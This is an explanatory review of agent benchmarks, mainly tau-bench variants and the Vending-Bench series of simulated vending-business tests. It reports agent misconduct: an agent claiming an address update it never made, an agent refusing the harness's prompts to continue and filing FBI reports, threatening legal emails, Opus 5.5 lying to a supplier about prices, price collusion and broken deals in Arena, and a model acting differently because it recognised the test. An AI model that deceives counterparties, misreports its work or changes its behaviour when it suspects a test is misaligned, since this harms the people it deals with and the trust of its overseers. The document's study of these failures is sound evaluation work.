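Ray and colleagues emphasise that voice agents in realistic conditions achieve only 30–45% of GPT-5's success rate. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and a caller won't tolerate long silences. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, averages 54% in text, only 3 points more than the best voice agent on a clean line. In telecom, xAI's voice agent easily beat GPT-4.1. Much of the gap to GPT-5 therefore probably comes from voice agents having less time to think rather than from speech itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the models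 also differ in other ways.

The realistic conditions lowered success rates further. In separate retail tests, accents reduced the average by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between companies. Accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by 1, but the accents came from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat this result as indicative only.

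Each voice agent also had its own conversational weakness. OpenAI's agent answered every caller but reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm" as if it were a request. xAI's interrupted callers almost once per turn, and Google's didn't respond to nearly a third of callers' turns.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents misheard names or email addresses, even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the accounts. One agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without calling a tool. Ray and colleagues ran most tasks only once per condition, so the results don't show whether a voice agent that handles a call correctly would do so again.

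By May 2026, according to Barres, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason. *DuplexWorld* (2026), which introduces a newer voice benchmark, describes the agents of August 2026 as far more capable than those that earlier tests measured.

### Which domains still separate models

Telecom no longer separates the top models. The best score in the 2025 paper was about 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which the company measures itself, now lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Telecom has 114 tasks, so these differences amount to less than one task.

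Models have more room to improve in banking. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The top score is twice the best in the τ-Knowledge paper, but Sierra has since revised the tasks, so the two may not be strictly comparable. The domain can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't rank these three because their scores differ by less than the value of one task, about a percentage point.

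Recent retail and airline scores are harder to compare because many come from developers' own tests. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* reproduces Aleph Alpha's figures for its Kolibri-1 model, which do let readers compare one model across all four text domains. Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking. Retail was the easiest domain for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but Kolibri-1 scored lower there than in telecom or airline.

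In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, because the newer tasks separated the strongest models better. By September, it had also replaced banking with a test of agents in simulated business software. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page still lists the voice benchmark as unsaturated.

### Customers with feelings

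A score of 99% applies to the test's customers, who are mostly cooperative. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses less even-tempered ones. It comes from Arizona State University rather than Sierra and has 580 new tasks in ten domains, from airlines to basketball. Each simulated customer has one of 22 emotions, such as exasperation, dread or relief, and a level of politeness, urgency and trust. The emotion stays the same during a run, but the customer expresses it differently depending on how the conversation goes. A customer who becomes dissatisfied enough can leave, and the run then counts as a failure.

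Each agent attempted every task three times with each of two language models playing the customer. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 55.9% of runs on average and in all three runs on 32.2% of tasks. When GLM-5.2 played the customer, the best agent, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 78.6% of runs on average and in all three runs on 66.5% of tasks.

GLM-5.3's scores depended heavily on which model simulated the customer. With the Qwen customer, its average was 51.9%, almost 27 points lower on the same tasks. The share of retail tasks it completed in all three runs fell from 94.3% to 45.7%, and the share of telecom tasks fell from 40.0% to 2.9%. The Qwen customer may be less patient or less clear, or GLM-5.3 may work better with a customer from its own model family. Either way, a τ-series score applies to a particular pairing of agent and simulated customer.

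It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from emotion. The main comparison has no emotionally neutral customer, and its tasks are longer than those in τ²-bench, averaging 6.5 tool calls against 3.2. GLM-5.3's poor telecom results therefore can't be compared directly with the near-perfect scores on τ²-bench. The tasks do seem solvable, since a person using the same kind of tools completed a selection of those that every model had failed.

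Empathy didn't reliably help agents succeed. Agents that responded with empathy also asked more follow-up questions, and when customers were happy, they succeeded less often. This is only a correlation, but extra questions are risky in a test where customers can leave.

Singh and colleagues also tested small models that other teams had trained as agents. One of these, Simia-Tau, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on 91,204 synthetic runs, apparently for τ-bench-style tasks. Across six of the new domains, it succeeded in 14.5% of runs, compared with 16.5% for the original Qwen3-8B. Another version of Qwen3-8B, which Singh and colleagues trained on 1,498 runs with emotional customers in four other domains, reached 20.7%.

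## Vending-Bench: whether an agent stays on task for months

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent loses track of what it is doing over a long run, a failure that rarely has time to occur in τ-bench's short conversations. The agent only has to order products, stock a vending machine, set prices and collect the money. Backlund and Petersson argue that an agent that can handle each of these steps but fails over several months lacks coherence rather than skill.

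The best evidence in the Vending-Bench paper is that the same model both succeeded and failed at the same business. In one run, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of its stock, worked out which products sold best and noticed that sales rose at weekends. In another, it sold nothing, declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI. The two runs had the same instructions, tools and starting money.

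Petersson explained the choice of business in a 2026 talk. In 2024, he and Backlund knew of practically no benchmarks for very long tasks. They doubted that an agent could run most kinds of company, so they picked one of the simplest. They also wanted to measure whether agents can acquire money, which an AI system would need in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said that any adult could run the simulated machine, and that even a fixed program could do reasonably well by checking what sells and ordering automatically. But he thought an agent needs long-term coherence to do very well, because it has to learn about demand over time and build relationships with suppliers to get lower prices.

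### Running the machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning, it receives a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email.

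To buy stock, the agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If an address belongs to a real company, GPT-4o writes a reply the next day, using information about the company from the search engine Perplexity. An order must include the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The agent gets an email when the goods arrive in a storeroom a few days later.

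The main agent can't stock the vending machine directly, so it has to instruct a sub-agent that can fill the machine, set prices, collect cash and list the machine's contents. The sub-agent stands in for the person or robot who would do the physical work in a real business. The main agent can later ask the sub-agent what it did.

The agent's history is limited to 30,000 tokens, so it also has a scratchpad and two databases, one that stores facts under labels and one that it can search by meaning. Agents used these tools poorly. Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never read from it, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

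The final score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, any cash still in the machine, and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

### Calculating a day's sales

A program calculates once a day how many of each product customers buy:

1. GPT-4o estimates three values for the product, which the program stores and reuses. They are a reference price, the base sales per day, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price.
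2. The program works out how far the agent's price is from the reference price, as a percentage. It uses this difference and the elasticity to raise or lower the base sales.
3. It multiplies the result by factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather.
4. It applies a factor for variety, which rewards a good range of products and penalises too many choices. The penalty can't reduce sales by more than half.
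5. It adds random noise and rounds to a whole number, which can't be below zero or above the number of items in the machine.

Before rounding, the calculation is roughly:

sales = B × (1 + e × (P − R) / R) × D × M × W × V + noise

B is the base sales, e is the elasticity, P is the agent's price and R is the reference price. D, M, W and V are the factors for day, month, weather and variety.

Here is an example with invented figures. A can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 8 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. The agent charges $2.50, 25% above the reference price, so the price factor is 1 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 and sales fall to 5. It is a sunny Saturday in June, and factors of 1.2 for the day, 1.1 for the month and 1.15 for the weather raise sales to 7.59. The machine offers slightly too many products, so a variety factor of 0.9 lowers sales to 6.83. Random noise adds 0.4,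 and the resulting 7.23 rounds to 7. But the machine contains only 6 cans, so the agent sells 6 and takes in $15.

The agent sees only that it sold six cans. It has to work out that demand is higher on Saturdays, or that a seventh customer found the slot empty.

In this example, restocking matters much more than finding the best price. If the cans cost $1.00 each and the machine is full, the agent makes $10.50 by selling seven at $2.50, or $11.00 by selling eleven at $2.00. If the slot is empty, it makes nothing. But larger pricing mistakes can be costly. GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the human participant but ended with less money because its prices were too low.

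An agent can also rely on ordinary expectations about snacks and drinks, because a language model estimated the demand for these products. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson suggested testing agents in a less familiar economy, where a $20 chocolate bar might outsell a $1 cola. Agents would then have to learn from their sales.

### The results from February 2025

Backlund and Petersson report five runs for each of nine models and one run by a person. The last two columns of this table give the average number of simulated days before sales stopped for good and before the agent's history reached 30,000 tokens.

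| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average items sold | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
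| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet's runs were either very good or very bad, which its average doesn't show. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two ended with between $476 and $500, so the three successful ones must have averaged about $3,370. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a single good run, which accounts for its average, and failed within a few days in the other four.

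Some of Sonnet's net worth was unsold stock. In its most successful run, it often ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of using what it already had in the storeroom. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was a different Sonnet run.

o3-mini made a profit in four of its five runs, but a smaller one. At times it just skipped from one day to the next, without restocking or emailing suppliers. Agents built on every model used their tools less as time went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days. Part of this decline came from runs that had already ended, but o3-mini's quiet periods also coincided with falling net worth.

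To see whether financial pressure was causing the failures, Backlund and Petersson varied GPT-4o mini's starting balance and daily fee. With a starting balance of $100, it sold far fewer items, and with a fee of $5 a day, no run reached 100 days. But removing the fee didn't increase sales. The agent seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day, so lack of money wasn't its only problem.

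The lowest net worth is a poor measure of how badly a run went wrong. The clock moves when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that never used one would presumably keep its $500. Four of the nine models averaged less than $500. An agent that breaks down early and stops using tools can therefore lose less money than one that keeps running its business badly.

Even so, Backlund and Petersson later ranked models by their worst run, because they cared most about how often an agent failed badly. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Grok 4 ranked first, Claude Opus 4 second and the human third. Petersson recalled that both models had made a profit in all five runs.

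Grok 4 also benefited from the test's limit of 2,000 messages per run. It used fewer actions per day, so its run covered more days of sales. The interviewer estimated that it made about four times as much money as the human over about five times as many days. The agents didn't know about the message limit, and Petersson agreed that profit per day might be a more interesting measure. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year.

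### What one human run can show

The human participant had no previous knowledge of the task and used the same instructions and tools through a chat interface. In five hours, the participant ran the business for 67 simulated days and made $344, or about $5 a day. The machine was still making sales at the end.

This run shows that an unprepared person could understand the task and make a profit, so it is hard to blame every failure on missing information or an impossible environment. But one run can't show how well people usually do or how often they fail. Backlund and Petersson expected human results to vary much less than the models', mainly because the participant, when asked, thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts.

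Ranking by the worst run favours the human, who had only one chance to do badly while most of the models had several. The averages are hard to compare because the human's run stopped after 67 days, when the business was still growing or at least selling, and some of the agents' runs lasted much longer. The human could also remember the whole five hours, while the agents' context held only the latest 30,000 tokens.

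The participant negotiated with suppliers, tried many products and searched for sales statistics but, unlike Sonnet, didn't discover that sales were higher on certain days. A different person might have noticed this and earned more, or made an expensive mistake early on.

Later researchers have compared agents with more than one person. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three people without e-commerce experience run a simulated online shop for a year. The best agent's average final assets were 27.3% of theirs. Three people is still a small sample, but the comparison doesn't depend on one person's luck or skill.

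### How derailment begins

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson traced began with a delivery. When the agent places an order, it receives an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived and tells the sub-agent to fill the machine. If the delivery comes later in the day, the storeroom is still empty and the sub-agent reports an error.

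A person could wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check the storeroom again in the afternoon. The agents often settled on a wrong explanation instead and acted on it for the rest of the run. Their explanations varied:

- In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location. It looked into permits for a new site and tried to get a tax number, but didn't fix the stocking problem.
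- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed the supplier every day with legal threats, and the deadline shrank from 30 days to one second. Over an order worth $272.50, it eventually demanded more than $30,000.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.
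- o3-mini searched for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began to write the names of tools in ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

The harness may have made recovery harder. Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the harness sent the same message telling it to continue its mission. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson said this repetition might be one reason the agents failed. He thought the failures were still informative, because a model is far from superintelligent if such a message can confuse it.

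These transcripts support the diagnosis of incoherence in the sense that the agents did damage by failing to question their first explanation when new evidence arrived. The initial error, misreading a delivery date, was small and could happen in a task lasting a few minutes. Many runs failed early. Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, so months of work can hardly be the cause. The quiet periods in o3-mini's longer runs are better evidence that an agent can start well and gradually stop pursuing its goal.

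### The report to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, and the sub-agent returned errors. The agent also misremembered the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales, when it was ten days of unpaid fees. The business still had most of its money, so it was in no immediate danger of bankruptcy.

The agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and emailed imaginary executives about a critical system failure. Then it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent treated each new charge as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

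Nobody replied, because the simulation generated answers only from wholesalers. The harness kept prompting the agent to continue, but the agent refused, saying that the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. It never resumed work, and its messages became stranger. In one, it stated that the business was impossible under the laws of physics.

In one of these messages, the agent listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still at risk. The table also lists Sonnet's lowest net worth as $476, so this run apparently appears in the benchmark's main score as a loss of just $24. Only the sales figures or the transcript show that the agent had stopped working.

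### A run that recovered

An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up early, writing at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was still replying to the reminders without doing any work. It asked for something else to do and offered to write a screenplay about a vending machine.

Around message 1,000, the agent began to write a story about itself in the third person. In the story, it checked its inbox without much hope. Later it reread an email and noticed the date. The email had come after its failed attempt to restock, which meant the products had arrived since then. The agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and sales resumed.

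The agent could have solved the problem hundreds of messages earlier. It already had the skill and information to do so, and only had to compare the date of an email with the date of its own attempt. This fits Backlund and Petersson's view that the individual steps were easy. But such recoveries were rare, and this agent wasn't deliberately looking for its error, so its recovery gives little reason to expect that other agents would recover the same way.

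Breakdowns of this kind have become less common. Backlund said in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that newer models always survive the full year in Vending-Bench 2. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 machines to run for 180 days, and all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. But four of the five models earned less on average than a simple set of stocking and pricing rules. Typical mistakes were less dramatic, such as reordering products that weren't selling or paying for a visit to add only four items to a machine.

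### Whether full memory was the cause

Backlund and Petersson conclude in their summary that the agents' failures don't stem from memory limits, the most obvious explanation. Memory limits could have caused failures if a long history confused the model, or if the agent forgot something important once it dropped out of the 30,000-token window.

The Vending-Bench results are mainly evidence against the idea that a long history confuses agents. The 30,000-token history was well within every model's limit. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled and its history had stopped growing. If a growing history were the problem, agents should have got worse while it was growing.

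Across the nine models, the Vending-Bench paper reports a correlation of 0.167 between the number of days until memory was full and the number of days until sales stopped. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The paper takes this result as evidence that a growing history couldn't be the only reason sales stopped.

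That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro's memory took 111 days to fill, about twice as long as any other model's, but its sales stopped after 25 days. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest results are also identical, for both net worth and items sold. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this, so its figures probably come from a single run.

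A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that full memory causes failure. The time until memory fills and the time until the agent goes wrong are both measured in simulated days. An agent that uses few tokens per day takes more days to fill its memory and also gets through more days before making a given number of mistakes, so the two numbers could rise together even if memory had no effect. Averaging over a few very different runs adds further uncertainty. A better test would compare, within each run, the message at which memory filled with the message at which the agent went wrong.

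The correlation is also weak evidence about forgetting. An agent could lose an important fact at any time after its memory filled, so sales wouldn't have to stop on a particular day even if forgetting were the cause. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after memory was full, which is consistent with forgetting playing a part. The delivery mistakes are better evidence against forgetting, because the agents misread recent events and could have corrected themselves by checking the storeroom.

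Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size directly by giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. Agents with more memory did worse. This counts against forgetting as the cause of failure, since a larger memory should have helped. But it also suggests that a longer history can hurt performance, which weakens their other argument. They acknowledge that models generally perform worse when they have more text to consider.

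The experiment is too small to be conclusive. It used five runs per memory size and only one model, GPT-4o mini, which had made a profit in just two of its five ordinary runs. Results vary so much that one or two lucky runs could change how the memory sizes rank. GPT-4o mini was also one of the weaker models, and a stronger one might make better use of extra memory. The agents with little memory didn't use their note-taking tools noticeably more, so they weren't making up for the lost memory by taking notes.

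In a later Latent Space interview, Backlund said that almost the main takeaway was that "very filled up context windows" crashed the models, and that developers weren't training models for long histories at the time. His account is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, although it fits the result that agents with larger memories did worse.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a similar vending simulator that keeps the model's history short. For each decision, the model receives the instructions, the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent events. GPT-4o still didn't complete the year in any of its five runs, which lasted 150 days on average and ended most often in bankruptcy, so an agent can fail without a long history. With the same limit, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 completed the year in every run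 and made average profits of more than $2,400.

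## Vending-Bench 2 and Arena: profit over a simulated year

The first Vending-Bench favoured agents that used few messages per day, and its scores included unsold stock. In November 2025, Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, released a second version that fixes both problems and makes the business harder to run.

### The new rules

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, every agent has one simulated year. The starting balance of $500, the daily fee and the sales formula are the same as in the original *Vending-Bench*.

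The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. According to the system prompt, the agent's primary goal is profit and the bank balance, and nothing else will count. Stock left in the storeroom on the last day therefore adds nothing to the score, so a good agent stops ordering in time to sell what it has. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash counts only once the agent collects it from the machine.

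Andon Labs used its experience running real vending machines to make the simulated business less orderly. Some suppliers now overcharge, or offer one deal and then try to substitute a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, and a supplier the agent relies on can go out of business. Customers can write at any time to demand a refund. The agent also gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

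*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of Andon Labs' page, adds that payments are irreversible, that the agent pays $100 per million tokens it writes, and that the harness trims the history when it reaches 69,000 tokens. Agents in the first version had less than half that much history.

A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs reports an average of 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, which would be at least 10,000 tokens per message. At $100 per million tokens, that output would cost the agent $6,000 or more. Most of those tokens are probably history that the harness resends to the model with each call.

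### Scores and costs

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with $5,478, according to Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. A year later, the best score was three times as high. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the company's later post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), and a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026). The table leaves out several models that scored between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

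| Model | Average final balance | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Each leaderboard average comes from five runs, and Andon Labs ran the three newer models in its September post six times each. With so few runs, small differences mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than Astra's spread of $1,074. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, and each has a spread of more than $1,000. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more convincing, because the bottom of Astra's range ($14,441) is above the top of Opus 5's ($13,276).

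Newer models from the same company don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, earned less than the older Opus 4.7. Grok models, however, improved with every release. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and finished with an average of $35. The average rose to $3,887 for Grok 4.5, $9,047 for Grok 4.6 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

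Researchers run each model only a few times because the runs are expensive. Five runs with Astra cost about $4,000. GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of Astra's balance for about an eighth of the price. Andon Labs calculates these costs from each company's list price for tokens and leaves out caching discounts, which companies give for text a model has recently processed. An agent's prompt repeats most of its history at every step, so the actual bill could be considerably lower.

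### What separates the leading models

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and to buy their products at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Steady work was rare in the first Vending-Bench, where every model's agents used their tools less as time went on. The leading models now all work steadily, so steadiness can't explain much of the difference in their profits, but buying prices can. If a can of soda sells for $2.50, an agent that buys it for $2.40 makes 10 cents, while one that buys it for $1.00 makes $1.50, fifteen times as much.

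When Vending-Bench 2 launched, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink. It also paid one supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have closed. Andon Labs thought the model trusted its suppliers too much. Gemini 3 Pro kept negotiating or looking elsewhere until it got a reasonable offer. In one of Opus 5.5's runs, the agent was paying $1.35 for a soda on day 6, then got another supplier to agree to $1.00 by lying about what it was already paying.

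Fable 5.2 shows how a capable model can do badly at this. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that the agent placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also bargained poorly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. If a can costs $1.00 and sells for $2.50, paying 40% more cuts the profit from $1.50 to $1.10, a 27% drop. Fable's final balance was 42% below Gemini 4 Carbon's, so higher purchase prices could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

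The agent was cautious because it recognised that it was in Vending-Bench. It recalled from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and when a customer complained, it suspected a test question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions both events. Andon Labs thinks that unwillingness to take risks explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that has read about the test may expect tricks and so behave differently from how it would when running an ordinary business.

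A drop between two earlier models also suggests that business skill matters more than coherence among the top models. Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the benchmark. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said the result made sense once the team read in Anthropic's documentation that the company had removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills. Nobody has tested that explanation by retraining the model with the missing part. Opus 4.8 also behaved better than Opus 4.7, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, so it may have passed up some dishonest ways of making money.

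Coherence still matters somewhat. Fable 5.2 also had trouble keeping track of what it had learned, and an agent that forgets which supplier was cheapest will pay more even if it bargains well. A steady rate of tool calls shows only that an agent is still working. A low balance, such as Grok 4.3's $35, doesn't show whether the agent stopped working or worked all year and bought badly.

### Arena: several machines in one place

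Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors, so an agent can lose customers to rivals if its prices are too high. Each agent runs its own machine at the same location, and its score depends only on its own balance. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that in a July 2026 round, human pseudonyms hid from the agents which model ran each machine, but not that their rivals were AI systems.

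An agent in Arena therefore faces decisions that don't arise when it works alone. It can undercut its neighbour, which brings in customers but may start a price war. It can buy stock from rivals or sell it to them. It can also propose that everyone keep prices high, as some agents did in July. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it.

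These are the balances from two rounds, next to what the same models earned alone:

| Round | Model | Arena | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

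Every model with a solo score for comparison ended with a lower balance when it competed. Opus 5's balance was about 37% lower than its solo balance, and it came second to a model it had comfortably beaten solo. Opus 5.5's was only 12% lower, which brought it level with Grok 4.7. Competing seems to require skills that the solo benchmark doesn't measure, such as anticipating a price cut or judging whether to trust an offer.

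There is little evidence for this, however. The September averages come from four games, of which GPT-6 Sol won three, and the $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 could easily be chance. An Arena balance also depends on the agent's rivals. GPT-6 Sol earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, but it faced different rivals, so the two balances don't show how much better the newer model is at competing.

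### How much could an agent earn?

A test scored in dollars has no obvious maximum. An agent that succeeds in 80% of τ-bench's tasks has 20% left to gain, but a balance of $16,484 could be close to the limit or far below it. When it launched Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimated what a good player might earn:

1. The player sells the most profitable product that any model had found in the first runs, a family-size bag of Doritos.
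2. The player negotiates suppliers down to half price.
3. The player uses the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock and price the machine.

Andon Labs calculated that this player would make $206 a day for 302 days, roughly the rest of the year after those first 60 days. That comes to $62,212, and the starting $500 brings the total close to the $63,000 that Andon Labs quotes.

Gemini 4 Carbon reached about 26% of $63,000, and GPT-6 Astra about 25%. The best models' results have been rising by roughly $822 a month, according to the trend line on Andon Labs' leaderboard. At that rate they would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, although progress may not stay linear.

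Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 figure without having a person run the business for a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as what "a strong human strategy" could earn, and concludes that top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The only human run in the original paper made about $5 a day, but it used the old rules and covered only the first 67 days, when a business is still getting started, so it doesn't refute the estimate of $206 a day. Without a full-year human run, nobody knows whether a skilled person would beat the current models, the best two of which earn more than $40 a day.

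The estimate also depends on several favourable assumptions all being true. A player might find the best product but get a discount of only 20%, or get the discount but misjudge how many bags customers want. Andon Labs considers the figure conservative because real machines can sell much more valuable things than crisps, and its own have sold tungsten cubes for $500. It also points out that the simulated suppliers are language models, so an agent could in theory persuade them to give away their goods. That agent would get a very high score by exploiting the simulation, and the score would be little evidence of how well it would run a shop.

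### Agents against a set of rules

A more direct way to judge an agent's balance is to compare it with what a simple program earns in the same simulation. Shi and colleagues did this in AutoVend, the October 2026 test with 20 machines, where four of five agents earned less than a set of simple rules.

The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Its orders normally arrive at a shared warehouse after three days. Each visit to move goods from there to a machine costs 35 yuan, however many items the staff add. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired one brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. A catalogue sets product costs, so the agent cannot bargain over them. Shi and colleagues based simulated demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

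The program decides how much to stock with a standard formula from inventory theory, called the newsvendor critical ratio:

critical ratio = C_u / (C_u + C_o)

C_u is the profit lost when a customer wants an item that isn't there, and C_o is the cost of having one item too many. If a missing snack loses 4 yuan of profit and a surplus one costs 1 yuan, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8, so the program should stock enough to meet demand in 80% of the periods between visits. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and refills the machines once a week. It chooses products by how well they have sold, and tries small price changes to see which increase profit. It uses only information that is also available to the agents.

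Final net assets count cash plus unexpired stock at cost, in thousands of yuan:

| | Final net assets | Shelf space filled | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 ± 34 | 89% | 3,950 |
| Simple rules | 211 | 65% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 ± 17 | 61% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 ± 27 | 82% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 ± 11 | 32% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 ± 42 | 42% | 517 |

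GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based baseline in all three of its runs, and no other agent beat it in any. The low averages therefore reflect consistently weak results, whereas in the first Vending-Bench they often came from one or two disastrous runs.

Keeping machines stocked seems to have mattered more than fine-tuning prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set prices closest to the best ones for the products on its shelves and threw away the least stock. But its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, even though it often had suitable products in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were the furthest from the best, yet its profit was more than four times Claude's. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its assets grew 2.9 times as much.

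The agents kept operating for the full 180 days but didn't get steadily better. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly on days 136–165 than on days 16–45. Shi and colleagues caution that weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. One GLM run is a clearer example. On day 163, the agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent sent all three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

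An agent like this is coherent in that it keeps pursuing its goal and recovers from errors within minutes, but it fails to carry the correction over to the following week. Vending-Bench 2's final balance would hardly reveal this weakness, because an agent can repeat a small mistake all year and still make a profit.

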